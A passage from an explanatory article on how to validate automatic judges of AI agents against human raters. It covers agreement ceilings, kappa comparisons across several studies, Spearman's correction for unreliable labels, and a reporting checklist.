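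Agreement between people is not a ceiling, because both people make mistakes. Suppose raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Three comparisons then give different results:

- Two raters agree on 82 per cent of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).
- A perfect judge agrees with one rater on 90 per cent, since it matches whenever the rater is right.
- A perfect judge agrees with the majority of three raters on 97 per cent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

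A judge that agrees with individual raters 82 per cent of the time is therefore about as accurate as one rater, and wrong on one run in ten. If it instead agrees with the *majority* of three raters 82 per cent of the time, it is right on only about 84 per cent of runs, which is worse than a single rater.

Rosset and colleagues compare their judge with the annotators' combined labels, but they compare the annotators only with each other, in pairs. This favours the judge, as does the fact that the annotators had already seen its verdicts.

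An automatic judge can agree much more with a majority label than with the individual people behind it. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan (2026)*, four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority label. Pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge therefore agreed with individual people only slightly more than they agreed with each other, though comparing only the 0.73 with the 0.53 would make it seem far better than a person.

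Judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other, even in a fair comparison. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voice agents resume a task after a user interrupts them. On whether the agent moved the task forward, the main judge had a kappa of 0.51 with people, who had 0.43 with each other. On the quality of the recovery, the figures were 0.41 and 0.40. Salimi and colleagues explain that one fixed judge scored every item, while each study divided the human work among about 30 people, who judged about 20 items each. Comparing the judge with a person therefore brings in only one person's quirks instead of two people's.

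A judge doesn't gain this advantage just by being fixed. If its ratings were as far from the group's average as a typical annotator's, it would on average agree with people only as often as they agree with each other. To do better, its ratings have to be closer to that average than most annotators' are. Such a judge may predict people's ratings well, but it will also repeat any mistake most of them make. The advantage in *IHBench* is small. On recovery quality, the main judge's raw agreement with people was 71 per cent, slightly below the 73 per cent between people.

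Matching human labels means even less when people hardly agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery (2026)*, a pilot study in astronomy, agreement between people who labelled the outcomes of research questions was only 0.17 (kappa). Every model tested agreed with the expert more closely than that, but the study still concludes that no judge can be validated against these labels. The next steps are to simplify the categories and measure human agreement again before scoring any judge.

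### Error or a different definition?

An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that Lù's raters had marked as successes. Some of the original labels may have been mistakes, but the two teams also defined success differently.

Lù's raters answered one question about whether the agent achieved the goal and another about whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. If an agent bought the right product and several others, the raters could mark the run as a success with side effects. Under Rosset's guidelines, the same run would almost always be a failure, so raters from the two studies could disagree without either making a mistake.

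The one rejected run that Rosset and colleagues illustrate does look like a mistake, since choosing a phone screenshot instead of a desktop one doesn't achieve the goal under either definition. For the other seven, it would help to first check whether the original raters had flagged side effects. If they had, the teams probably disagree about the definition. If not, the original raters could recheck the runs under their own guidelines.

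The audit is also small. One expert rejected 8 of 30 passed runs, and the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 14 to 44 per cent. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of failed runs that someone passed.

Errors on this scale could change a ranking. Lù's experts gave the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.0 per cent and the one built on GPT-4o 31.3 per cent. If an audit rejected 27 per cent of the Claude agent's successes and 20 per cent of the GPT-4o agent's, their rates would fall to 24.1 and 25.0 per cent, putting the GPT-4o agent ahead.

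Replacing people with programs doesn't avoid the problem. In Lù and colleagues' study, the experts' labels put GPT-4o ahead of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, 31.3 per cent to 22.3 per cent, but the benchmarks' own rules put it behind, 16.3 per cent to 19.5 per cent. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 tasks from four tests of agents that use software tools. The official verdicts, from programs or AI judges, differed from the experts' on 92 tasks (18.5 per cent).

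A verdict can differ from the benchmark's without being wrong. Li found that one AI judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalized a habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Which agent is better depends on whether that habit matters to customers. Li therefore treats test results and database checks as "reference standards, not ground truth", and it is sensible to treat human labels the same way.

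### Correcting a correlation for unreliable labels

Random errors in human scores weaken their correlation with a judge's scores, even if the judge is good. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human scores × reliability of the judge's scores)

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with a human panel's average scores. The panel's reliability is 0.75, as in the earlier design with three raters and four criteria, and the judge's is 0.90. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.75 × 0.90) = 0.73. This estimates how strongly the two sets of scores would correlate if neither contained random error.

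The formula also implies that a judge can correlate with a human panel more strongly than a second panel would. Two separate panels, each with a reliability of 0.75, would correlate at 0.75, but a perfect judge would correlate with either one at √0.75, or about 0.87.

The correction needs the reliability of the scores that the project compared. If the project compares the judge with a panel's average but enters the reliability of a single rater, the corrected correlation will be too high. In the example, a reliability of 0.35 would give a correlation of 1.07, which is impossible. A poor reliability estimate from a small pilot can also produce an impossible value.

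The formula also assumes that the judge's errors and the raters' errors are unrelated. If a confident closing message raises both their grades, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness. *BenGER (2026)*, a test of AI systems on German legal reasoning, therefore adds the average size of the difference between the judge's grades and people's, and their agreement on pass or fail.

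Correcting for random error in the ratings also can't show whether the raters were the right people to ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one automatic judge with two groups who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores. Both groups' average scores were reliable, so the correction barely narrows the gap. Even if the crowdworkers' reliability were only 0.50, it would raise 0.07 to 0.10. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did, so the two groups were apparently measuring different things.

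### What to report

A reader can't tell from the phrase "validated against human labels" which of these problems a project has avoided. The checklist below covers what they would need to know.

| Report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Who judged | How many raters in total and per run, their expertise, and whether any were the requesters |
| What they judged | The exact question, the definition of success, and how side effects count |
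| What they saw | The full record or a summary, the final state, the agent's closing message, and any automatic verdict |
| Raw labels | Every rater's first label, before discussion, with codes that identify the rater, run, task and agent |
| Agreement on each criterion | The counts of matching and differing labels, at least one coefficient corrected for chance, and an interval that allows for repeated tasks |
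| Variance components | The estimates for raters, tasks, criteria and their combinations, with intervals, and any that came out negative |
| Disputed runs | How many there were, how the project settled or dropped them, and whether another method changes the scores or ranking |
| Checks on undisputed runs | How many unanimous labels someone reviewed, and how often requesters disagreed with them |
| Automatic judges | Agreement with individual raters and with the combined label, reported separately, and which group of raters each figure refers to |
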